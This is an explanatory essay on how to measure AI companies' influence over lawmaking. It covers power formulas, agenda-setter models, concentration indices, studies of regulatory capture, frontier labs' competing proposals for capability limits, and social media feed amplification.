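Suppose the chair of a legislative committee is deciding whether to schedule a debate on a bill about AI audits. If a large AI company stays silent, the chair leaves the bill off the calendar with probability 0.40. If the company objects, the probability rises to 0.75. The company's power over the chair in this matter is 0.75 − 0.40, or 0.35. Kim and colleagues call this difference degree.

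Dahl's formula resembles Barry's measure of decisiveness, but it compares how likely B is to respond in a certain way rather than A's chances of getting what it wants. B's response need not be a vote. In the example, it is keeping a bill off the agenda, but it could also be a belief. If 70% of people accept a merger after using an ordinary chatbot and 82% accept it after using a slanted one, the difference is 0.12. So the formula can cover all three faces of power, as long as someone can estimate both probabilities.

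Comparing the results is harder. The figure for a committee chair and the figure for one newspaper reader can both be 0.35, but the chair's choice affects everyone the bill would have covered. Dahl thought it possible to rank American senators by their power over foreign policy and, separately, by their power over tax and fiscal policy. Ranking people within one subject avoids having to weigh influence over a tax against influence over a treaty.

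Anticipated reactions cause a different error. The chair may drop the bill before hearing from the company, expecting it to object. The probability is then 0.75 whether or not the company says anything, so the formula gives zero even though the chair is deferring to the company. The comparison misses this kind of power because it changes only what the company does. To find it, the investigator has to ask what the chair would do if the company wanted something else.

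### A unanimous vote for a weak law

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares Dahl's measure with the political scientist James March's idea of power as the ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes. March's idea describes agenda control well, because whoever decides which proposals come to a vote rules out all the others.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal worked out how much such a person can gain. They had in mind officials like a school superintendent who wants the largest budget voters will approve, and who may sincerely believe the schools need it. Voters can accept or reject the superintendent's proposal, but they cannot offer their own. If they reject it, a legal fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

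The same reasoning works for an AI law. Suppose its strictness runs from 0 to 10, and the status quo is 0 because there is no law yet. Each legislator wants the result closest to their own preferred level. The median legislator, who has equal numbers on either side, wants 5. If anyone could propose amendments, the result would be 5, because a majority prefers 5 to any alternative. But a gatekeeper, perhaps a committee chair, wants 2, and this person decides what comes to the vote and allows no amendments.

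The gatekeeper proposes 2. The median legislator votes in favour, because a law of 2 is three points from their ideal and no law is five points from it. Everyone else who wants more than 1 also votes in favour, including a legislator who wants 9. If nobody wants less than 2, the vote is unanimous. Agenda control has moved the result by 3, from 5 to 2, but a researcher who followed the procedure Dahl used in New Haven would find no conflict to study, because there is no recorded disagreement between the gatekeeper and the legislature.

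The gatekeeper's leverage depends on how much the legislators dislike the status quo. When the alternative is 0, the median legislator will accept anything up to 10. If a law of strictness 4 already exists, they will accept only a result between 4 and 6. The gatekeeper can no longer get 2 and does best by leaving the existing law alone, so agenda control moves the result only 1 away from the median legislator's preferred 5. Romer and Rosenthal found that voters can be better off when an official may impose some tax without their approval, because the official can no longer threaten them with no service at all. For AI, the model implies that a gatekeeper who wants weak rules has the most influence where no rules exist.

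Calculating the difference of 3 requires knowing that the median legislator wanted 5. A majority for 2 over 0 shows only that most legislators wanted more than 1, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as failed amendments, earlier drafts or confidential interviews.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model on school budgets in Oregon, where each district's fallback depended on a base figure tied to its 1916 spending. The officials proposing budgets could not change that figure, which varied widely between districts. If the model is right, among otherwise similar districts whose fallback is below what the median voter wants, those with the lowest fallbacks should approve the largest budgets. AI laws rarely allow such a clear comparison, but a researcher could look for legislatures with similar members and different existing rules.

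The model also assumes that voters know what they are choosing between. Lupia (1992) examined votes on laws where voters lack this knowledge. He showed that, under certain conditions, any uncertainty among voters leaves them choosing between the status quo and the agenda-setter's preferred policy, neither of which need be close to what the median voter wants. Voters' knowledge of a proposal can therefore matter as much as who wrote it.

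### Changing what an actor wants

The distance between two results is not always a good measure of the gatekeeper's power. Suppose the rules change so that the gatekeeper can refuse to open the subject, but anyone may propose amendments once it is open. Opening it would lead to 5, three points from what the gatekeeper wants, while keeping it closed preserves 0, only two points away. So the gatekeeper keeps it closed. Agenda control now moves the result by 5 points instead of 3, although the gatekeeper has fewer options than before and likes the result less.

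Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, offer a better comparison. They give an actor somebody else's preferences, work out how the result would change, and compare this with the change that would occur if the actor were a dictator. For two actors, A and B, the formula is:

A's power = (S now − S if A wanted what B wants) ÷ (S if both wanted what A wants − S if both wanted what B wants)

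S is A's satisfaction with the result, always judged by A's actual preferences. With more than two actors, the calculation is repeated for each other actor's preferences and the results are averaged.

The gatekeeper who can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal wants 2, and the legislature, treated as one actor, wants 5. An actor's satisfaction is zero at its ideal and falls by one for each point of distance. The gatekeeper gets 2, so its satisfaction is 0. If it wanted 5, it would propose 5, which is worth −3 by its real preferences, so the numerator is 3. The result would be 2 if both actors wanted 2 and 5 if both wanted 5, so the denominator is also 3. The gatekeeper's power is therefore 3 ÷ 3, or 1, the score of a dictator. The table gives the same calculation under each set of rules.

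| Rules | Result | Distance from 5 | Gatekeeper's power | Legislature's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free amendment, and the gatekeeper cannot block | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Take-it-or-leave-it proposal | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Free amendment, but the gatekeeper can block | 0 | 5 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

As expected, the gatekeeper now scores higher when it controls the proposal than when it can only block. The legislature's score is negative because wanting a strict law leaves it with no law at all. If the legislature wanted only 2, the gatekeeper would open the subject and the result would be 2, which is closer to 5 than the present result of 0.

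Görlach and Motz ran similar calculations for a committee and a legislature, drawing the preferences and the status quo at random. With three legislators, the committee's average power was 0.64 when it could make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and 0.24 when it could only block.

Their measure separates power from luck. In one of their examples, two players divide a cake. The first player has a 90% chance of automatically getting the whole cake. Otherwise, the second player proposes a division and takes everything. The first player gets 90% of the cake on average but has zero power, because the result would be the same even if they wanted to give it all away. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) makes the same distinction using a citizen who has no vote but happens to agree with the majority.

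The measure also covers the case of the committee chair who drops a bill before the company objects. The chair would have scheduled the bill if the company had wanted it, so the company has power without having to act.

All this requires a model of how decisions are made, and the researcher must decide who belongs in it. Suppose a consumer group that wants a strictness of 9 watches the legislature but has no part in the decision. Adding it to the model as a third actor lowers the blocking gatekeeper's power from 0.33 to 0.24, only because there is now another set of preferences to try. In *Mapping Power Relations*, De Luca (2025) objects that researchers can choose the range of preferences at their discretion. Görlach and Motz's final formula uses only the preferences of the actors in the model, so most of that discretion lies in choosing the actors.

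Basteck and Lojkine look at an actor's "menu", the set of results it could bring about by wanting different things, which avoids borrowing preferences from other actors. They develop the idea for procedures in which nobody gains by misstating their preferences, but it is useful here too. The gatekeeper with a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can obtain anything from 0 to 10, while the one who can only block must choose between 0 and 5. For an investigator with limited data, listing the results an actor could have obtained may be more realistic than calculating a precise score.

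Neither approach deals well with perception shaping. Suppose the gatekeeper has no control over the agenda but supplies the legislature's AI advisor, which persuades the median legislator to want 2 instead of 5. Legislators can propose any amendment, and they still choose 2. The result and the vote are the same as with the take-it-or-leave-it proposal. But the gatekeeper and the median legislator now want the same thing, so Görlach and Motz's formula divides zero by zero. If the advisor had moved the median legislator only to 3, the formula would give the gatekeeper a power of zero, because changing the gatekeeper's preferences would not change the vote.

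However, these calculations vary one actor's preferences and take everyone else's as given. A researcher can work around this if the advisor influences legislators by hiding facts. Görlach and Motz allow some players to know less than others, so the model could include an earlier stage in which the gatekeeper chooses what to reveal to legislators, whose underlying aims stay fixed. If the advisor changes those aims, the researcher has to measure the change itself by finding out what legislators would have wanted otherwise. Here they would have wanted 5, so the advisor has moved the result by 3, as much as the take-it-or-leave-it proposal did.

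### How concentrated the power is

A good estimate of one company's influence doesn't show whether power is concentrated, since many companies might have similar influence and push for different outcomes. Economists often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among five firms scores 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a five-firm market scores 4,000 if one firm has 60% and the others have 10% each. Kim and colleagues note that American antitrust authorities use the index to assess the potential for market dominance.

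The score depends on which quantity the shares measure. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83% of the AI chip market by value, which contributes 6,889 points by itself. Someone studying the advice lawmakers get should instead use shares of the briefings they read, and someone studying the public should use shares of the answers people see.

An index of market shares can also understate concentration when firms want the same thing. Suppose five equal companies supply all the AI advice that legislators use, and all five steer them away from developer liability. The market scores 2,000 if the investigator calculates the index by firm, but 10,000 if the investigator groups firms by position, because all the advice pushes one way. If three firms opposed liability and two supported it, the score by position would be 60² + 40², or 5,200. The investigator has to repeat the calculation for each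 issue, because firms that agree about liability may disagree about whether developers should publish their models.

Counting by position also helps with overdetermined outcomes. If any four of the five companies could keep liability out of the briefings, each would look powerless alone. Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, found a similar pattern in the European Union. They applied an earlier version of their measure to a model of the legislative process fitted to decisions from 2009 to 2019. The European Parliament had the most influence of any single institution. The European Commission and the Council of Ministers looked weak individually because they usually wanted similar things and either could veto a change that both disliked. Their joint influence far exceeded the Parliament's. An investigator who suspects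 that companies are aligned should therefore also change the preferences of the whole group at once.

These power scores should not go into the Herfindahl-Hirschman formula as if they were market shares, because they can be negative, as the legislature's was, and need not add up to a fixed total. It is safer to report the concentration of what companies control or supply, and to estimate the companies' effect on outcomes separately.

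A claim that concentration is growing needs measurements from at least two dates. Suppose two of the five companies first oppose liability, two support it, and one wants a compromise. The score by position is 40² + 40² + 20², or 3,600. Two years later all five oppose liability, and the score by position is 10,000. The score by firm stays at 2,000 throughout, so market shares alone would not show this change.

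Five companies may come to give legislators the same view without any change in power. Each may have been persuaded separately by the same research, in which case legislators are still hearing from five independent sources. Or a trade association may have got the companies to agree, so that one organisation now decides what all five say. To distinguish these cases, the investigator could look for shared instructions or funding, and for what happened to any company that departed from the shared position.

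## Who decides which AI questions reach lawmakers

A company that wanted to keep developer liability off a legislature's agenda could slant an AI assistant, but it could also brief committee staff, suggest witnesses for hearings, or persuade officials to talk about AI in terms that leave liability out. Researchers have looked for this kind of influence in interviews, news reports, hearing transcripts and public comments to government agencies. Each source in that list is closer than the one before it to what lawmakers and officials did. These studies suggest where to look, but none shows that an AI company kept an issue from lawmakers who would otherwise have taken it up.

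### What people in the field say

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews, held in January and February 2024, about American policy on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for many tasks. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, along with academics, researchers, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. In 15 interviews, they named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine.

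According to the interviewees, companies tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They run workshops on which harms deserve attention, directing it to text and image generation so that police and military uses get less. They also publish voluntary safety policies, which then become the starting point for regulation. And they like to argue about technical details, which the former congressional staffer compared to debating the military about its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing".

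Some of these examples are agenda control, such as when a company gets a workshop devoted to image generators and so keeps other uses of AI off that day's agenda. Others are perception shaping, such as when a company convinces a senator that regulation helps China. The figure of 15 includes both, so it is a poor measure of how common agenda control is in the strict sense.

Wei and colleagues may also have raised the figure by having the interviewer show people a table of mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, which makes it easy to agree. But people did not agree to everything on the table. Only one interviewee discussed information overload, which means giving officials more material than they can assess, and only one mentioned companies obstructing procedures.

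A more serious weakness is that Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose models. The study therefore left out the people best placed to explain what the companies were trying to do, or to offer an innocent explanation. Wei and colleagues recruited participants through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, so 15 out of 17 participants holding this view does not mean that 88% of experts do.

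Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. That judgement depends on what the public interest requires, and interviewees proposed 14 goals that AI regulation might serve. Interviews like these are most useful for finding possible mechanisms of capture, which an investigator can check against documents.

### What gets into the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), counted reported events instead of opinions. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", including lobbying, political donations, sponsorship of research, hype and disregard for existing law, and found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

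The team's choice of articles matters a great deal. They drew 25 at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum, a pool deliberately made up of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from the news agency Reuters. To find these, the team searched Google News for coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, and got 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, then those with titles containing words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "summit" or "rule", then the 181 that looked relevant, and sampled from those.

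Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles, so the combined figure of about 12% depends mostly on how many articles came from each source. With 75 articles from the forum and 25 from Reuters, the same rates would have given about 31%. All 25 forum articles contained at least one mechanism, as expected given how people had picked them, while 11 of the Reuters articles contained none.

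The Reuters set is the better guide, but only to what Reuters covers around big summits. Reporters write about events, so if a committee chair never schedules a hearing on liability, there is usually no article for a researcher to code. Coding news articles is therefore much better at finding open lobbying and lawsuits than agenda control.

Deciding which mechanisms an article describes also takes a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44, and had nothing in common for 35. In one case, a reader had classed a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The pairs then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This probably removed many mistakes, but two other readers might not have arrived at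 the same 249 labels.

Something can also count as an "instance" without having affected any policy. A company that ignores copyright law counts, whether or not a regulator goes easier on it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes further than their counts support. They found about three mechanisms per Reuters article around the Paris summit in early 2025, up from about two in the earlier periods. The increase could mean that companies were trying harder or reporters had become more interested in the subject.

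### What senators heard and repeated

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines transcripts of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, covering about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Guided by Lukes's work on perception shaping, Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared.

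Three claims stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that serves American values and need light regulation to keep their lead. Leach calls the third claim "AI nationalism".

The best evidence that senators picked up ideas from the industry is that one senator gave the same examples of AI's benefits as an industry executive had, but left out his caveat. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

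Other examples don't fit as well. Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Also at the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforces Chinese values, well before some of the industry testimony that Leach credits with laying out the idea. Booker and Coons may have heard these things from companies in private, but they may equally have got them from newspapers, colleagues, or ordinary American politics, where people worry about China without any prompting from industry.

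The number of industry witnesses is also uncertain. Leach's text gives ten out of 16 participants, but the appendix lists 21 participants. It classes eight of them as purely technology industry, or 13 including people with partial or former ties. Affiliation is also a poor guide to what a witness wants. For example, the 13 include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

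That pause is the closest example in the hearings of a suppressed issue. Bengio and another signatory, Stuart Russell, testified at the second hearing, where Blumenthal, the chair, mentioned the idea but set it aside as unrealistic, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach attributes this to a belief in inevitability that the industry promotes. Blumenthal's remark may also have been an accurate forecast of what the Senate would pass.

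Leach worked alone, reports no second coder and had no other legislature for comparison. The study would be stronger if it included what the same senators had said about AI before the first hearing, and if a second person coded the passages without knowing who was speaking. The case for industry influence would be much stronger if senators began to call AI inevitable only after companies briefed them, and senators whom no company briefed did not.

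### What agencies received and what they changed

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider those comments before finishing the rule. They also ask for comments before proposing anything. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 40 federal consultations about AI from ten agencies. They left out very short comments, most of them from individuals, and copies from mass campaigns, which reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. Then they used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited.

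The researchers were testing for "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical material. They found little sign of it in the comments. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited well over twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

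Of 779 commenters, 38 organisations accounted for about 55% of all citations to a commenter's own material. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so an investigator worried about self-citation would do better to look at particular organisations than at "industry".

The result is evidence against only one mechanism in one channel. Businesses could still have substantial influence, because a company that can meet officials in private has less need to support its case with citations. Tran and colleagues had no data on outcomes, partly because many of the consultations have not led to regulation.

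Their selection also removed the cases that matter most for agenda control, because they included a consultation only if the agency later responded, for instance with guidance or a report. If an agency asked about developer liability and then dropped the subject without responding, the consultation would not be in the data. Agencies also decide what to ask before anyone comments.

The most direct method is to trace a company's request into the final policy. Tran and colleagues report that studies of American rules on subjects other than AI disagree about how often comments succeed. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited came with no change to the binding text. Agencies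 often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they do this to protect their rules in court. So a researcher who counted citations as successes would overestimate the influence of those groups.

Only fragments of such a trace exist for AI. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed described lobbying over the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had joined Mistral, pressed for a provision exempting the company from requirements. Industry also tried to raise the computing-power threshold above which a model would count as advanced. These accounts include a request and the person who made it, but a trace also needs the drafts from before and after the request.

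Even a complete trace can overstate a group's influence, because officials may have already planned to make some of the changes it requested. Suppose companies ask an agency for 50 changes to a draft rule and get 20, while campaigners ask for 50 and get 10. The companies appear twice as successful. But internal emails show that officials had decided to make 12 of the companies' changes and two of the campaigners' before any comments arrived. Excluding those, the companies got eight of 38 changes (21%) and the campaigners got eight of 48 (17%).

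The investigator would then have to ask why officials wanted the 12 changes. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the period before anyone drafts a proposal might be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like. If the companies met officials during that period, the 12 changes could be the companies' greatest success. Calendars, early drafts and meeting dates are therefore more useful to the investigator than the comments.

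### Comparing the agenda with what people worry about

If an issue never came up, investigators have no request to trace, but they can compare what lawmakers discuss with what the public worries about. The table uses invented figures for a legislature that held hearings on four AI issues.

| Issue | Share of public concern | Share of hearing time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 40% | 10% | 30 |
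| Privacy | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Election deepfakes | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Competition with China | 10% | 30% | 20 |

The agenda gap is half the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

agenda gap = ½ × (30 + 10 + 20 + 20) = 40%

Halving the sum avoids counting the same time twice, since every extra minute on deepfakes is a minute less for another issue. The result means that the legislature would have to move 40% of its hearing time to other issues to match public concern. The gap is zero when the two columns agree and 100% when lawmakers spend all their time on issues that nobody is worried about.

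The gap depends heavily on how the investigator groups the issues. If the investigator combines job losses with competition with China as "the economy", and privacy with deepfakes as "harm to individuals", public concern is 50% for each group, hearing time splits 40 to 60, and the gap falls to 10%, even though the hearings are the same. The investigator should therefore fix the categories before looking at the hearings, and report the gap under more than one set of categories.

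An issue that neither the pollster nor the legislature mentions adds nothing to the gap, even if a company has suppressed it. Open-ended polls help a little because they let people name their own worries. Perception shaping can also reduce the gap. If a company persuaded the public to care about these four issues in the same proportions as the legislature does, the gap would be zero even though the company's influence had grown.

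A large gap may also have nothing to do with power. Lawmakers may need more time for an unfamiliar technical subject than for a familiar one. They may also lack jurisdiction. The hearings Leach studied took place in a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which is not an obvious place to discuss unemployment. Some issues are also more urgent than others. A hearing on election deepfakes is much more useful before an election than after it, regardless of poll results.

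Comparing legislatures can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose the gap in one state rises from 20% to 40% after a large AI company opens a lobbying office there. In a neighbouring state with similar voters and committees, where the company has no office, it rises from 15% to 20% over the same period. The gap grew by 20 points in the first state and 5 in the second, so the extra 15 points need an explanation specific to the first state. This calculation removes the effect of any lasting difference between the states' committees and of any news event that affected both states equally.

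However, the company may have opened its office because the legislature was about to take up AI. Two states are also too few, for the same reason that Gary and East Chicago were. With several dozen states, an investigator could see whether the agenda usually changes before or after the office opens. It would also be better to track the share of time given to the issue the company wants to avoid, because campaigners can widen the overall gap as easily as companies can.

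### Choosing what to measure

An actor can also influence the agenda by choosing the measure everyone else uses, which Wei and colleagues treat as a form of agenda-setting. One of their interviewees complained that companies present demographic diversity in generated images as the main test of AI ethics, which draws attention away from jobs, inequality and democratic control.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives four possible next words equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower figure. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on perplexity limits and not cross one until they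 can understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that a week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train or test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning,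 which may be more dangerous.

Whoever picks the measure used to set limits on AI models could decide which models regulators discuss. Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, illustrate this. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and its o3 model about 0.902. On Anthropic's own capability index, where a higher score means a more capable model, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, while a limit at 140 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o3 but not GPT-4.5.

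So OpenAI's measure can miss the model that Anthropic's index rates as stronger, but a company created that index too. Each developer calculates loss on its own private code, so the companies' figures can't be compared directly. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside body to check the results, while Kaplan raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies.

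The proposal was not a successful use of agenda control. A rival published detailed objections within two weeks, and no legislature had adopted the measure by early December. Pachocki also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress by publishing the figures. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of AI companies, thanked OpenAI for sharing them and called perplexity "a good candidate for one such metric" in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

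The companies' agreement may matter more than their dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed three other measures: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Like perplexity, these concern how fast AI is advancing and whether its developers can control it. A legislator couldn't learn from any of them whether AI is putting people out of work or who pays when it causes harm.

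This is reasonable, since the companies were trying to prevent a loss of control over AI, and measures designed for one risk can't be expected to detect another. But lawmakers with no existing rules to fall back on may accept the measures they are offered and treat AI policy as settled, much as legislators in the agenda-setter model accept a weak law because they prefer it to none. An investigator could test for this by listing the measures that independent researchers, unions and consumer groups had proposed before November 2026 and checking which ones appear in bills. If the outsiders' measures were missing mainly from bills that companies had helped draft, that would be evidence of agenda control. If they were missing whether or not companies had helped, lawmakers may simply have found them less useful.

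### One plan, two readings

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for AI legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the most advanced work. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

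A leading AI developer that asks for regulation may see a danger and want the government to restrain every company, including itself, or it may want rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks's charge is the second, and it fits the oldest theory of capture, in which established firms welcome strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect this in AI. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own.

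Other evidence suggests the opposite. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because special interests might capture it, yet concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. This concession is more persuasive because the paper opposes central regulation. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would get rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of those three doubted that developers were seeking such barriers, since they had not yet turned AI into a successful business, but the interviews took place in early 2024 and that reason no longer holds.

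Sacks's charge is premature as a claim about what has already happened. The plan is not law, so it has produced no policy that could go against the public interest. It is better to treat the charge as a prediction and look for evidence that would be likely on one reading and unlikely on the other.

Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators voluntarily does little to show whether the company means what it says, because a company seeking an advantage over its competitors could be expected to do the same. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, since this costs them nothing extra and forces competitors to catch up.

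A company's response to amendments would be more informative. If the audits and evaluators cost every developer $40 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 10% for one that earns $400 million. Exempting small developers would remove the large company's advantage, but the company could object in good faith that a small developer might also build something dangerous. A public fund that pays for small developers' audits would remove the advantage while keeping the safety rule for everyone. Opposing the fund would therefore suggest that a company wants the rule to burden its rivals, since a company that wants it for safety has little reason to object.

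The details of the waiting period could help in the same way. If every developer has to wait 60 to 90 days, the leading companies keep their lead. A wait only for developers with the most advanced models would give their rivals time to catch up, so a leading company's support for it would be hard to explain as an attempt to protect its position.

An investigator should also compare what companies say in public with what they ask for in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation publicly are much less supportive in private. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes a similar complaint about OpenAI from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He called some of the company's published policy ideas good, but pointed out that its executives were also backing a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.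 For Amodei's plan, the useful documents would be draft bills, notes of meetings with lawmakers, and any requests to soften provisions that the essay supports.

Accusations of regulatory capture can also shape the agenda. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some claims about capture, particularly when a company's accusation against others suits its own interests. They cite a study of Boston, where the idea that the taxi industry had captured its regulators helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire industry. If Sacks's charge led a committee to drop Amodei's plan without examining it, developers that prefer no rules would benefit. An investigator could check whether those developers had supplied the argument, and whether lawmakers who repeated it discussed the audits and the waiting period or only Anthropic's motives.

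## What social media platforms show and hide

Legislators often take up issues that voters are already discussing, and many voters now find those issues on social media. The companies that run the platforms choose which posts people see first. An owner can therefore change what millions of people discuss without deleting any posts.

### How ranking sets an agenda

A feed algorithm first collects posts that a user could see, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) reports that strangers supplied about half of the "For You" feed on X in late 2024, up from 37% in 2023. The algorithm then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post. In April 2023, X, then called Twitter, predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to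 *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). Finally, the algorithm ranks the posts using these predictions, with some filters and adjustments.

The order of posts depends on how much each kind of engagement counts, so a company can reorder everyone's feed by changing one number, without any rule about politics. In a simplified example, a user has a 5% chance of liking a news report about an AI bill and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an insulting post about the bill's sponsor, the chances are 3% and 4%. If a reply counts half as much as a like, the report scores 5.5 and the insult scores 5, so the report comes first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the report scores 15 and the insult scores 43, so the insult comes first.

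A post's position matters because people stop scrolling. Ye and colleagues assume that the top fifth of a feed gets 70% of users' attention, a figure they base on TikTok and YouTube. In a feed of 500 posts, their formula gives a user a 30% chance of seeing the hundredth post and a 3% chance of seeing the three-hundredth.

When a feed's ranking regularly favours some groups over others, it resembles the "mobilization of bias" that Bachrach and Baratz described, in which ordinary procedures have that effect. But a feed doesn't make decisions for a community. An issue that ranks low may disappear from public discussion and still reach a legislature by another route, so evidence about feeds is only part of the evidence for agenda control over policy.

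Researchers have measured the influence of ranking in four main ways.

| Method | What researchers compare | What they can attribute to the company | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout inside the company | Users with a ranked feed and users whom the company randomly left without one | The difference ranking makes to what people see | Why ranking makes that difference |
| Field experiment | People whom researchers randomly assign to different feeds | The effect of a feed on what those people think and do | Which part of the algorithm is responsible, and how it affects society as a whole |
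| Test accounts | Automated accounts that differ in, for example, whom they follow | Differences in what the platform recommends to them | Whether real users get the same treatment, and whether the owner intended it |
| Search for breaks | An account's reach before and after a certain date | A sudden change that similar accounts do not share | Whether the company or an outside event caused it |

### Twitter's holdout group

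When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), written by a team that included Twitter employees, compared this group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of other users. It examined posts made between April and August 2020 by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries.

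Their measure was the amplification ratio:

amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological users who saw them) − 1

If 6% of users with ranked feeds and 4% of users with chronological feeds see a party's posts, the amplification is 50%. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained significantly more from ranking than the main left-wing party; in Germany, there was no significant difference. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

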